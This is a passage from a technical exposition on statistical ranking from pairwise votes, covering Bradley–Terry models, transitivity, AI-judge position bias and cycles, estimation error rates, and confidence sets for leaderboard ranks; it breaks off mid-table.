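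Most tests assume that preferences are transitive and look for evidence that they aren't, so data may pass only because there are too few votes to reveal a violation. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, starts from the opposite assumption, so rejecting it supports weak transitivity. Suppose that, with 100 votes per pair, A beats B 52 times, A beats C 70 times and B beats C 68 times. The test statistic is 13.4, well above the 5% threshold of 4.2. The votes support transitivity even though they leave the order of A and B open, because C comes last either way. If all three counts were 52, the statistic would be only 0.16, and reaching the threshold with the same percentages would take about 2,650 votes per pair. The test also requires independent votes and the same number for every pair, so it doesn't suit Arena's data as they stand.

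### Independence from irrelevant alternatives

Under Luce's choice axiom, the odds between two items don't depend on what else is on offer, a property called independence from irrelevant alternatives. In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gerard Debreu objected that this is implausible when some items are near-copies. He imagined a listener who chooses a recording of a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time. A second recording of the same symphony, under another conductor, does equally well against Debussy, and the listener is indifferent between the two Beethoven recordings. The strengths of the three recordings are therefore in the ratio 3:2:2. When all three are on offer, the axiom gives Debussy a probability of 3/7 and the Beethoven recordings a combined 4/7, even though a second version of the symphony gives the listener no obvious reason to like Debussy less.

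The Bradley–Terry model fits every pair in this example exactly, so adding a near-copy to a leaderboard of pairwise votes can't split the vote.

Similarity between models can still matter when voters compare only two at a time. Suppose that a developer fixes one small fault in a language model. Voters prefer the new version to the old one 90% of the time, but each version wins half its votes against a very different rival. Under Bradley–Terry, and even under strong transitivity, the new version should beat the rival at least 90% of the time. Ameli and colleagues added correlations to the model to handle cases like this, but these hardly improved predictions of Arena's votes.

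### Keeping the order and dropping the curve

Some evidence suggests that strong transitivity is more realistic than any particular curve. Shah and colleagues quote a 1997 study by Ballinger and Wilcox, who "soundly rejected" every curve they tried but usually did not reject strong transitivity.

In theory, dropping the curve loses little accuracy if strong transitivity still holds. Suppose voters compare every pair of n items once, and we measure error as the average squared difference between estimated and true winning probabilities. Shah and colleagues prove that the best achievable worst-case error falls in proportion to 1/n for the Bradley–Terry model. Under strong transitivity alone, it falls at least as fast as (log n)²/n. Under only moderate or weak transitivity, it never falls below a fixed positive constant, however large n is, so those conditions are too weak to guarantee accurate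 estimates.

The method that achieves the faster rate searches over all possible orders of the items, and Shah and colleagues suspect that no fast algorithm can achieve that rate. A practical alternative, which simplifies the table of results by discarding its weaker patterns, has an error proportional to 1/√n. If voters compare each pair only with probability p, the 1/n and (log n)²/n rates are divided by p. These results require every pair to have the same chance of being compared, but Arena does not choose pairs that way.

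For ranking, even strong transitivity is unnecessary if we are content to rank items by their Borda scores, which are their average probabilities of beating the other items. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, study the simplest method, counting wins. In their design, each pair has r chances of being compared, and each chance leads to a comparison with probability p. They average over all n items, including an even contest with itself, which doesn't affect the order. Counting wins finds the correct top k items, with an error probability of at most 1/n¹⁴, if the gap in this average between places k and k + 1 is at least

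8 × √(log n / (npr))

No method can do much better. If the gap is smaller than one seventh of the square root, every method will, in some cases, fail at least one time in seven, even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. Recovering the whole ranking requires a large enough gap between every pair of neighbours in it.

The constants leave a wide range of gaps that neither the guarantee nor the impossibility result covers. With 50 items and 100 votes on every pair, the guarantee requires a gap of 22 percentage points, while the impossibility result applies below 0.4 points. Most neighbours on a leaderboard would fall in between.

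Shah and Wainwright also ran simulations with 500 items. Counting wins always found the top 125, even after they added an item that beat those 125 and lost to all the others. Spectral MLE, an algorithm designed for Bradley–Terry data, failed in that case. The ordinary maximum likelihood estimate would have found the top 125, because every pair had the same number of comparisons, and on such data Bradley–Terry scores put items in the same order as their wins.

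When some pairs are compared more often than others, counting wins ignores the strength of each item's opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by assuming that a logistic curve relates differences in strength to win probabilities, so the choice of pairs matters more without that assumption.

### Independent votes

Suppose ten voters each cast ten votes on A against B, and A wins 60. If the votes are independent, the standard error of A's win rate is 4.9 percentage points. But if six voters always choose A and four always choose B, there are only ten separate opinions, and the standard error is 15.5 points. We can detect this dependence by checking whether results vary more from voter to voter than chance would explain. The same problem arises when someone asks an AI judge the same question repeatedly and counts every reply as a new vote.

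Dependence among votes from the same voter doesn't usually bias the scores, but it makes their confidence intervals too narrow. Resampling whole voters instead of single votes gives a more accurate measure of uncertainty.

### Judges who differ

Judges may agree on the order of the items but differ in how reliably they can tell them apart. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge k a positive number γₖ (gamma) for this:

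P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

A judge with γ near 0 chooses almost at random. Doubling every γ and halving every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so Xu, Tan and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the logarithms of the γs to sum to zero. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows, with errors that become approximately normal, if the pairs and judges are drawn uniformly at random and the items are not all equally good.

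Pooling these judges breaks the rule that odds multiply. Suppose two judges have γ of 0.5 and 2, and A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1. In the pooled votes, A beats B and B beats C with odds of about 3, but A beats C with odds of about 6 instead of 9. In simulations, Xu, Tan and colleagues found that 95% intervals from the ordinary Bradley–Terry model contained the true scores less often as votes accumulated, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. Intervals from the judge-aware model contained the true scores close to 95% of the time.

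The scores are distorted more than the ranking. Every judge in this model is more likely to prefer the item with the higher score, which means the higher-scoring item also has more expected wins when the pairs are balanced. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would then recover the correct order with enough votes.

Xu, Tan and colleagues also had ten AI judges compare answers from 20 language models in older Arena data. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.9955 for the judge-aware model and 0.9699 for the ordinary one. The judge-aware model put GPT-4 first instead of third, but its top three scores were 0.728, 0.725 and 0.701, with margins of error of about 0.21, so their order is uncertain. Its intervals were 5% narrower on average, which Xu, Tan and colleagues take as a sign of greater precision. But its scores were also closer together, so its average interval was 20% as wide as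 the distance between the highest and lowest scores, compared with 14% for the ordinary model.

Since every γ is positive, this model can't describe judges who disagree about the order. Such judges can produce a cycle even if each is consistent. In an example from Shah and colleagues, two fifths of judges rank the items A, B, C, another two fifths rank them B, C, A, and the remaining fifth rank them C, A, B. A then beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Mixing prompts that favour different language models can also produce a cycle.

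### Which answer comes first

The simplest correction for presentation order multiplies the first item's strength by a constant. *DIAL* (2026) traces this idea to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. An evaluator can check whether the correction is necessary by showing each pair in both orders and seeing whether the verdicts change.

AI judges often fail this check. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), some verdicts on pairs of summaries depended on the summary's position rather than its content, and the layout of the prompt determined which position the judge favored. *BayesJudge* (2026) found large differences between judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders for 794 pairs and the first position in both orders for one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 68 and 38. A separate constant for each judge could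 describe both judges well, but a single shared constant would describe neither well.

A language model can change its verdict when two texts swap places without being biased towards either position. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, tested six language models and found similar error rates whether the better text came first or second. Such inconsistency is closer to random noise, and a constant for order would do little to reduce it.

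### Cycles in AI judges' votes

If people vote once on each pair of three items, the results can form a cycle even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. This happens 25% of the time if the items are equally good, and 18% of the time if their strengths are 4, 2 and 1. The model implies that the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is as common as its reverse, so a clear imbalance between the two would be evidence against the model. Weak transitivity fails only if the underlying probabilities form a cycle.

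Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles at both levels. They had AI judges compare 20 language models in all possible pairs on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally compares every model with one baseline. They showed each judge every pair of answers twice in each order, averaged its stated probabilities, and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

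GPT-4-Turbo's preferences as a judge violated transitivity on 4.0–8.5% of prompts, depending on which three language models it compared. The rate was highest when all three were similar in strength. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21–23%. These figures count cases such as A beating B, B beating C, and A tying with C as violations. When such cases were excluded, the rates fell to 0.2–2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.2–2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so most of the violations depended on near-ties.

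Order effects explain many of the rest. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three similar language models, its preferences violated transitivity on 68 prompts, and on 67 of them swapping the order of the answers changed at least one preference. Asking the judge to reason before answering made it less sensitive to order but raised the number of violations to 153.

Other studies have found widely varying rates of cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when they judged long answers. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges had overall rates of only 0.8% to 4.1%, but each produced at least one cycle on a third to a half of the documents. On the worst document, one judge's rate was 30%, which is higher than coin tosses would give on average.

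Cycles on single prompts largely disappear when results are combined across prompts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found none among the overall win rates of the 20 language models, although one cycle appeared when they used a single judgement per pair, with the answers in random order. They also point to a subtler inconsistency, in which GPT-4-Turbo drew level with GPT-4o but won 72% against Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o won 68%. If we treat each prompt as one independent vote, this gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it is weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model.

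The ranking still depended on the baseline. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked the language models by their win rates against each of the 20 in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same position throughout. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all pairs gave a ranking slightly closer to Arena's human ranking than AlpacaEval's was. With a correction for answer length, the rank correlation with Arena was 0.964 for Bradley–Terry and 0.950 for AlpacaEval.

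*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) provides stronger evidence against a single order, based on language models' own preferences, including their choices in moral dilemmas. For every language model and dataset tested, violations of strong transitivity were more common than random noise around any single order could explain. Human votes on answers may not behave the same way.

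### What an extra parameter can fix

Adding parameters works when the failure is simple and repeatable. Constants can account for position, and γ can account for differences in judges' sharpness. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a term for each judge's affinity with each language model, which can capture a judge's preference for its own answers. But if every judge favours the same language model by the same amount, the votes look exactly as they would if that language model were better, and only outside information about quality can separate the two explanations.

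No model that applies an increasing curve to the difference between two fixed scores can represent a cycle in the underlying probabilities, because all such models satisfy strong transitivity, whatever the curve. Representing a cycle requires either a separate adjustment for some pairs or more than one number per item. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) takes the second approach, by assuming that a small number of patterns can describe the whole table of winning probabilities.

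## How accurately the scores can be estimated

Statisticians have proved how fast the error in Bradley–Terry scores shrinks as votes accumulate, how many votes it takes to find the best items, and what distribution the errors follow. These guarantees all assume that the model is exactly right, meaning that each vote is an independent draw whose probabilities come from the fixed scores of the two items compared, so chance is the only source of error.

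### A random comparison graph

Most of the theory uses the same simple setting. Each pair of the n items enters the comparison graph with probability p, independently of the other pairs, and every pair in the graph receives L votes. The difference between the highest and lowest scores is at most a constant that does not depend on n. Each item then has about np opponents and npL votes, and there are about n²pL/2 votes in total.

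The graph has to be connected, and if it isn't, the most likely reason is that some item has no opponents. A given item has no opponents with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is close to exp(−np), so the expected number of isolated items is about n × exp(−np). That number is 1 when np equals log n (the natural logarithm). With 100 items, log n is 4.6. If p is 0.02, an item has two opponents on average, and about 14 items have none. If p is 0.1, the expected number of isolated items drops to 0.003. For large n, the graph is almost certainly connected if np exceeds log n by any fixed percentage, and almost certainly disconnected if np is below log n by any fixed percentage. Raising L doesn't help, because extra votes on the same pairs add no edges.

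Arena as a whole is far above this threshold. The 129 language models that Ameli and colleagues studied had about 54 opponents each, and log 129 is 4.9. A narrow category of prompts could easily fall below the threshold.

The limit on the range of scores matters because votes in lopsided contests provide little information. The information in a vote is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the first item wins. It is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time and 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time.

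### Two ways to compute the scores

The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of scores at which each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. It exists only if the results satisfy Ford's condition, which they do with high probability in this setting once np is a large enough multiple of log n. Earlier proofs required a penalty that pulls the scores towards zero. *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2020) proved that the estimate is just as accurate without the penalty.

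The main alternative is rank centrality, which Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) introduced. It is a spectral method, meaning that it computes the scores from an eigenvector of a matrix. The matrix describes a random walk between items. Let d be a number at least as large as the number of opponents any item has. At each step, a walker on item i picks at most one opponent, choosing each with probability 1/d. If it picks j, it moves there with probability equal to j's share of the votes between the two. Otherwise it stays on i. The walker therefore tends to move towards items that win more often. An item's estimated strength is the fraction of time the walker spends on it in the long run, and its score is the logarithm of that strength.

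In the earlier example with 30 votes per pair, A beat B 20 times, A beat C 24 times and B beat C 20 times. Each item has two opponents, so d can be 2. A walker on A moves to B with probability 1/2 × 10/30 = 1/6, and a walker on B moves to A with probability 1/2 × 20/30 = 1/3. In the long run the walker spends 4/7 of the time on A, 2/7 on B and 1/7 on C, which gives the same strengths of 4, 2 and 1 as maximum likelihood. The method works because the walker moves between any two items equally often in each direction. Moves from A to B make up 4/7 × 1/6 = 2/21 of all steps, and moves from B to A make up 2/7 × 1/3 = 2/21. Whenever the vote shares match the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly, time spent in proportion to strength balances the moves between every pair.

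Real votes rarely match the model's probabilities exactly, and when they don't, maximum likelihood and rank centrality usually give different estimates. In the altered votes, where A beat B 24 times, B beat C 24 times and A beat C 20 times, maximum likelihood still gives A, B and C strengths of 4, 2 and 1, while rank centrality gives them 3.5, 1.5 and 1.

Negahban and colleagues tested rank centrality on simulated votes for 400 items whose strengths varied by a factor of ten. Its error was about the same as that of maximum likelihood and shrank in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of votes per pair. Ranking items by the share of votes they won did worse because some items faced stronger opponents than others, which caused an error that remained even with more votes per pair.

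### How fast the errors shrink

Both methods achieve the same rates, which Gao, Shen and Zhang (2022) collect in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*. With probability close to 1,

sum over all items of (estimated score − true score)² ≤ C / (pL)

largest value of (estimated score − true score)² ≤ C log n / (npL)

where C depends only on the range of the scores. Nobody can improve on either rate. Whatever method an analyst uses, some set of scores within the range produces an error of at least this order.

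Dividing the first bound by n gives an average squared error of order 1/(npL), or one over the number of votes per item. The second bound is larger than this average by only a factor of log n, which arises because the bound covers the item with the largest error. The largest of n roughly normal errors is around √(2 log n) standard errors, or 2.8 for 50 items.

The second bound, on the largest error, matters more for a ranking because a small average error could hide one badly misplaced item. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017) proved this bound for rank centrality and for maximum likelihood with a penalty in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*. In their simulations with 200 items, the largest relative error was not much larger than the overall relative error. Accuracy depended on the total number of votes, with almost no difference between covering more pairs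 and covering fewer pairs more often.

These bounds can't supply error bars, because the proofs don't give a usable value for C, and C may be very large when the scores are far apart. Chen, Fan and colleagues also worked out how their guarantees depend on κ, the ratio of the greatest strength to the smallest. The number of votes their proofs require grows as κ² for rank centrality and as κ⁴ for penalised maximum likelihood. On Arena's scale, a spread of 400 points makes κ equal to 10, which multiplies these requirements by 100 and 10,000. They left open whether such large factors are necessary.

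### Finding the top K items

Often the aim is only to identify the best K items, in any order. The difficulty then depends on the gap between places K and K + 1. Chen, Fan and colleagues measure it as the difference between those two strengths divided by the greatest strength, written Δ_K. They prove that both methods find exactly the right set, with high probability, from a total of about

n log n / (Δ_K)²

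votes, up to a constant. An earlier result by Chen and Suh shows that no method can succeed with a smaller order of votes. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the votes needed. The proof follows directly from the bound on the largest error: if every estimated strength is within half the gap of the truth, no item can cross from one side to the other.

Chen, Gao and Zhang replaced the unknown constant with an exact one. Let Δ now be the gap between places k and k + 1 on the log-odds scale. Maximum likelihood finds the right set, for large n, if npLΔ² exceeds

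2V × (√log k + √log(n − k))²

by any fixed percentage. If it falls short by a fixed percentage, then every method fails at least 95% of the time in the hardest cases. (This second half of the result also requires a fairly large L.) V is the effective variance: V/(npL) is roughly the largest variance that the estimated score of an item right at the edge of the gap can have. It equals 4 when all items are about equally strong, and rises as the scores spread out.

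The formula comes from the largest estimation errors in each group. The most underestimated score among the k best items is too low by about √(2 log k) standard errors, and the most overestimated score among the rest is too high by about √(2 log(n − k)). The gap has to be larger than the sum of these two errors.

Suppose that 50 nearly equal items have 100 votes on every pair, so that npL is 5,000. Identifying the top five then requires a gap of about 0.13 between fifth and sixth place, or 22 points on Arena's scale. If the scores may spread over 400 points, V rises from 4 to about 10 and the required gap rises to 35 points. For a given gap, the wider spread therefore multiplies the votes needed by about 2.5, not by 10,000. Under the same formula, nearly equal items with a one-point gap would need 2.5 million votes per item, or about 63 million in total. This is a worst case, in which every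 item sits at the edge of the gap. But gaps of about a point are typical between neighbours on Arena, where 50 points separate first place from fiftieth.

Few people need the set to be perfect, so Chen, Gao and Zhang also studied partial recovery, where the error is the share of the true top k that the estimated top k leaves out. When k is a fixed fraction of n, that share is at most about

exp(−npLΔ² / (8V))

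for maximum likelihood. Doubling the votes roughly squares the error, so a procedure that misses 10% of the items would miss about 1%. A short list is harder to get right than a long one. To get most of a top five right, npLΔ²/V must exceed 2 log n, but for a top quarter it only has to keep growing, however slowly.

Rank centrality follows the same formulas as maximum likelihood but with a larger effective variance, so it needs more votes for the same accuracy. The two variances are equal only when all scores are equal. Rank centrality is less efficient because it weights an unexpected win by the combined strength of the two items, so results against strong opponents count for more, whereas maximum likelihood gives such a win the same weight whoever the opponent was.

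The number of extra votes rank centrality needs to estimate a score as accurately as maximum likelihood depends on the item. Suppose half of an item's opponents are as strong as it is and the other half are nine times as strong. The variance formulas in Gao and colleagues' paper imply that rank centrality needs 73% more votes for this item. If the second half are instead one-ninth as strong as the item, it needs only 5% more.

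Chen, Fan and colleagues called both methods optimal, which is correct up to a constant factor. In their simulations, the two methods identified the top ten items equally well, but those simulations used only two scores, one for the top items and one for the rest. Chen, Gao and Zhang show that such a case behaves as if the range of scores were zero. In all their experiments with more varied scores for 200 items, maximum likelihood did better.

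### Standard errors for the scores

To attach a margin of error to a score, we need the distribution of its error, not just a bound on its size. Simons and Yao showed in 1999 that the errors of maximum likelihood estimates approach a normal distribution as n grows, provided that voters compare every pair. In 2020 Han and colleagues extended this to values of p above roughly n to the power −1/10. This still requires a dense graph. With 1,000 items, voters must compare about half of all pairs.

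Gao and colleagues reduced the requirement to np, the average number of opponents per item, being well above (log n)^(3/2). For 1,000 items, that threshold is about 18 opponents each, or 2% of pairs, ignoring constants. One vote per compared pair is enough. Liu and colleagues' approach works with similarly few compared pairs, but according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), it requires at least (n log n)² votes on each. For 50 items, that is about 38,000 votes per compared pair.

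The central result in Gao and colleagues' paper is a formula for the error itself:

estimated score of item i − true score of item i ≈ bᵢ / dᵢ

The term bᵢ is the sum, over item i's opponents, of i's actual share of the votes minus its true probability of winning, P, so it measures how lucky the item was. The term dᵢ is the sum of P(1 − P) over the same opponents, which is the rate at which the item's expected results improve as its score rises. Dividing bᵢ by dᵢ therefore converts the item's luck into units of score.

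Suppose that 20 items are about equally good and voters compare every pair 100 times. Each item is in 1,900 comparisons and should win about 950, but one wins 980 by chance. When scores are nearly equal, an item's expected wins rise by 19 × 100 × 0.25 = 475 per unit of score, so the 30 extra wins make its estimated score too high by about 30/475 = 0.063, or 11 points on Arena's scale.

This same 475 is also the information about the item's score, so the standard error is 1/√475 ≈ 0.046, or about 8 points. A 95% interval for a single score extends almost 16 points in each direction. The standard error for the gap between two items is about 11 points. Four times as many votes would halve the standard errors and the width of the interval.

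The Arena data that Jung and colleagues analysed contain about 3,700 decisive votes per language model. If every contest were even, the standard error of a model's score with that many votes would be about 6 points. Uneven contests would make it larger.

The hard part of the proof is showing that what b/d leaves out is negligible. An item's estimated score depends on the estimated scores of its opponents. The errors in those scores should largely cancel out over many opponents, but they depend in part on the votes between the opponents and item i, so we can't treat them as independent of which opponents i was compared with. Proofs usually handle this by refitting the model without item i. The new scores are independent of the votes involving i and barely differ from the old ones.

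Leaving out one item worked for the earlier error bounds but is too crude here. Even when voters compare every pair, it bounds the leftover only by √log n times the typical error, which doesn't show that the leftover is small. Gao and colleagues therefore applied the same method to the leftover itself, using fits that omit a second item as well. This lowers the bound to (log n)^(3/2)/(np) times the typical error. Their condition follows because this bound becomes negligible relative to the typical error only if np is well above (log n)^(3/2). They suspect that leaving out more items would weaken the condition further.

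In the simulations with one vote per compared pair, the normal curve fitted very well for 500 or more items. The simulated graphs were much denser than the theorem requires, with about 240 opponents per item when there were 500 items, so they don't test the sparsest graphs it covers.

The formula gives standard errors and can also be used to construct an interval for a single item's rank. It also shows that maximum likelihood achieves the smallest possible constant in the total squared error, while rank centrality does so only when all the scores are equal.

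### Growing lists and fixed lists

All these results apply as the number of items grows. A much older kind of guarantee keeps the items fixed and lets the number of votes grow. Yan, Xu and Yang (2011), in *Grouped sparse paired comparisons in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe consistency and normality as standard in that case. The graph only has to be connected, with the number of votes growing on every edge. It needn't be random, and there is no condition on p.

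The standard errors come from inverting the information matrix for all the scores together, as *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) does for scores that sum to zero. For the 20 equal items, this gives a standard error of 0.044, compared with 0.046 from the formula for growing lists. That formula leaves out the errors in the other items' scores and the effect of centring, which together change the result by 5% with 20 items and by almost nothing with 500.

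The older theory doesn't automatically carry over to long lists because each new item adds a score to estimate. Suppose an evaluator compares each of a growing number of language models once with baseline 1 and once with baseline 2, and never compares the baselines with each other. A model that beats both baselines or loses to both gets an infinite score and provides no information about the gap between them. Every other model has one win and one loss, so maximum likelihood places it exactly halfway between the baselines. Among these models, the odds that baseline 1 won its comparison equal the true odds of baseline 1 beating baseline 2. But maximum likelihood fits those odds to a comparison between baseline 1 and a model at the halfway point, so half the estimated gap matches the whole true gap. As the evaluator adds models, the estimated gap therefore approaches twice the true one. Collecting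 more votes per pair would correct this error.

A public leaderboard partly fits the theory for fixed lists, because its list of models is finite and some pairs have hundreds of votes. But many other pairs have few votes or none, and the theory for growing lists is more relevant to them.

### Uneven comparison graphs

Real platforms choose some pairs more often than others. Gao and colleagues' result still holds if the most likely pair is at most a constant factor more likely than the least likely one. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the error for any given graph that is well enough connected, without assuming that pairs are chosen at random.

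One bound on the estimation error treats the votes as an electrical circuit. Each vote is a wire of resistance 1 between the two items compared, so 100 votes on a pair make a connection of resistance 1/100. The effective resistance R between two items is the resistance a meter would measure between them across the whole network. Resistances add up along a chain, and R falls when several routes connect the items. For evenly matched items, the variance of the estimated gap between two scores is about 4R.

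If 100 votes compare A with B, 100 compare B with C, and none compare A with C, the resistance between A and C is 2/100 and the standard error of their gap is 49 points. Adding 100 direct votes between A and C reduces it to 28 points. If only ten votes connect two groups of items, the resistance between an item in one group and an item in the other is at least 1/10. The standard error of the gap between them is then at least 110 points, no matter how many votes compare items within each group.

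With λ for the spectral gap, a number that is small when the graph is easy to cut in two, the error in the gap between two items is at most a constant times

√(R log n) + (log n)² / λ

The first term depends on the pair, while the second is the same for all pairs. Earlier bounds on total error mostly used the spectral gap alone, and *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) points out that those bounds do not give the correct rates. A single item with few votes lowers λ for the whole graph, even though most of the other score differences may be easy to estimate.

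Consequently, if n times the smallest comparison probability is well above (log n)², all the estimated gaps approach their true values as n grows, however much more often a platform shows other pairs. The proof that ordinary standard errors are valid for a pair also requires the first term to be clearly larger than the second, so that the pair's own random error outweighs any bias from the rest of the graph. Gao and colleagues proved that standard errors can be valid without that condition for sparse random graphs, but they may fail in the comparison with two baselines. The resistance between the baselines shrinks as language models join, because each adds another route, but the second term doesn't shrink unless each pair gets more votes. Confidence intervals for the gap between the baselines could then be very narrow and centred on the wrong value.

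### If the probabilities are wrong

All of these results assume that the Bradley–Terry probabilities are correct. Chen, Fan and colleagues leave open the question of how to test the model's fit. Fang and colleagues note a further assumption, that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on how strong the items are, but Arena deliberately favours close contests.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) object mainly to giving each language model a fixed score. In *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models Evaluation*, they develop error rates for scores that vary freely with the prompt. The order of the two language models in the earlier example depends on the share of prompts about code. Raising that share from 30% to 40% moves the gap between them by 21 points, almost twice the standard error of a gap between two of the 20 equal items.

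## Confidence sets for ranks

A standard error measures the uncertainty in an item's score, but leaderboard readers usually care about its rank. A rank confidence set is a set of positions, such as {2, 3, 4}, that contains the item's true rank with a stated probability. There are several ways to compute these sets from votes, and they offer different guarantees.

### What a guarantee covers

The table lists the guarantees that papers on ranking usually offer, at the 95% level.

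| Guarantee | What holds at least 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| Marginal rank set | The set for one item, chosen in advance, contains its rank |
| Simultaneous rank sets | The sets for all items contain their ranks at once |
| Top-K test | An item outside the top K does not pass as a member |
| Top-K confidence set | The set contains every item that belongs in the top K |
| Set of orderings | The set contains the true order of the whole list |

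A marginal guarantee applies to an item that someone picks before seeing the votes. It does not apply to whichever item finished first, because a high finish partly reflects luck. It also does not cover several items jointly.

A top-K test avoids false inclusions by admitting an item only if there is strong evidence that it belongs in the top K, whereas a top-K confidence set avoids omissions by keeping every item that the data don't strongly rule out.

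A set of whole orderings can be more informative than a separate set of ranks for each item. Suppose the votes establish that A is better than C and that B is better than D, but nothing else. The rank sets are {1, 2, 3} for A and B, and {2, 3, 4} for C and D. Eight orderings fit these sets, but only six also keep A above C and B above D. The order A, D, B, C, for example, gives every item a rank in its set but puts D above B. Wang and colleagues' confidence diagrams describe sets of orderings.

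### Ranks from intervals for scores

Gao and colleagues use their standard errors to construct a marginal set under the Bradley–Terry model. Let ρᵢ (rho) be the square root of the information about item i's score, so that its standard error is 1/ρᵢ. A 95% set for the rank of item 1 takes four steps:

1. Give item 1 the interval: estimated score ± 1.96/ρ₁.
2. Give every other item i a wider interval: estimated score ± √(2 log n)/ρᵢ, increased by some small fixed percentage.
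3. Count the intervals that lie wholly above item 1's (n₁) and those that lie wholly below it (n₂).
4. The set is every rank from n₁ + 1 to n − n₂.

If every interval contains its item's true score, then n₁ items really are better than item 1 and n₂ are worse, so item 1's rank must be in the set. The interval for item 1 can miss its true score 5% of the time, which uses up the whole error allowance. The other intervals must therefore contain their true scores almost always, so they are made wide enough to allow for the largest error on the list.

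The journal version of Gao and colleagues' paper gives the half-width for item 1 as 1.96 × ρ₁, which appears to be a misprint for 1.96/ρ₁. In their limit theorem, the error in a score multiplied by ρ approaches a standard normal variable, so the half-width must divide by ρ, as their formula for the other items does. For the 20 equal items with 100 votes on every pair, ρ is about 21.8, and the correct half-width is 0.09 on the log-odds scale. The printed formula gives 43, which would make every rank set run from first to last.

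On Arena's scale, the intervals in this example extend 16 points either side of item 1's estimate and about 20 points either side of the others (leaving out the small extra percentage). Another item therefore counts as better than item 1 only if its estimate is more than 35 points higher. With so short a list, at least one of the 19 wider intervals misses its item's score about a quarter of the time, so they are not right "almost always". The rank set is more reliable than these intervals because it can make a false claim only if item 1's interval and another item's do not overlap. If all 20 items are equal, this happens less than 3% of the time.

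*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure to rank 11 methods for measuring how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Three methods had rank sets that included first place, two running from 1 to 3 and one from 1 to 4. Five methods shared the set from 7 to 11. The procedure was applied to each method separately, so there is no 95% guarantee that all 11 sets contain the true ranks at once.

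The width of these sets is also hard to interpret because the comparisons were simulated. For each of 20 combinations of language model and dataset, McCabe and colleagues compared every pair of methods 100 times, each time drawing a plausible performance figure for each method and counting the higher one as a win. Drawing 1,000 times would have narrowed the sets without adding evidence about the methods.

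### Why overlapping intervals can mislead

Suppose two items have independent estimated scores of 0.5 and 0, each with a standard error of 0.15. Their 95% intervals run from 0.21 to 0.79 and from −0.29 to 0.29. The standard error of the difference is √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.21, so the 95% interval for the difference is 0.5 ± 0.42. This interval excludes zero, so the data support ranking the first item higher even though the two items' own intervals overlap.

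Comparing the ends of the two intervals assumes that both estimates could be off by the full margin in opposite directions, which is unlikely. A gap of 0.42 is enough for the difference to be significant, but the intervals separate only when the gap reaches 0.59. Getting them to separate at 0.42 would take twice as many votes.

The overlap rule is too strict for a single pair, since it separates two equal items only 0.6% of the time, not 5%. It is too lenient for a long list, because each pair adds another chance of error. Among five equal items with equal standard errors, the rule wrongly separates at least one pair just under 5% of the time. Among 20 such items, it does so more than a third of the time. Arena derives its rank spreads from score intervals, so the spreads share both problems if each interval has 95% coverage only on its own.

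Intervals for scores also depend on the choice of zero point. Some analysts set the score of a baseline to zero, and any error in measuring the baseline then enters every other score. If the baseline in the 20-item example had a tenth as many votes as each of the other items, the standard errors of the other items' scores would be about 26 points instead of 8, but the standard error of the gap between any two of those items would still be about 11 points.

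### Ranks from intervals for differences

An item's rank depends only on the signs of its score differences, so we can start with intervals for those differences. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (2020), Mogstad, Romano and colleagues developed this approach for rankings of places, but it works for anything with estimated scores. Avelar Menendez and colleagues use it for ranks at a given prompt.

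In the earlier example with 30 votes per pair, A beat B 20 times, B beat C 20 times and A beat C 24 times. The estimated scores for A, B and C are 0.69, 0 and −0.69.

| Difference | Estimate | Standard error | Interval with multiplier 1.96 | Interval with multiplier 2.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.69 | 0.325 | 0.06 to 1.33 | −0.07 to 1.45 |
| B − C | 0.69 | 0.325 | 0.06 to 1.33 | −0.07 to 1.45 |
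| A − C | 1.39 | 0.351 | 0.70 to 2.07 | 0.57 to 2.21 |

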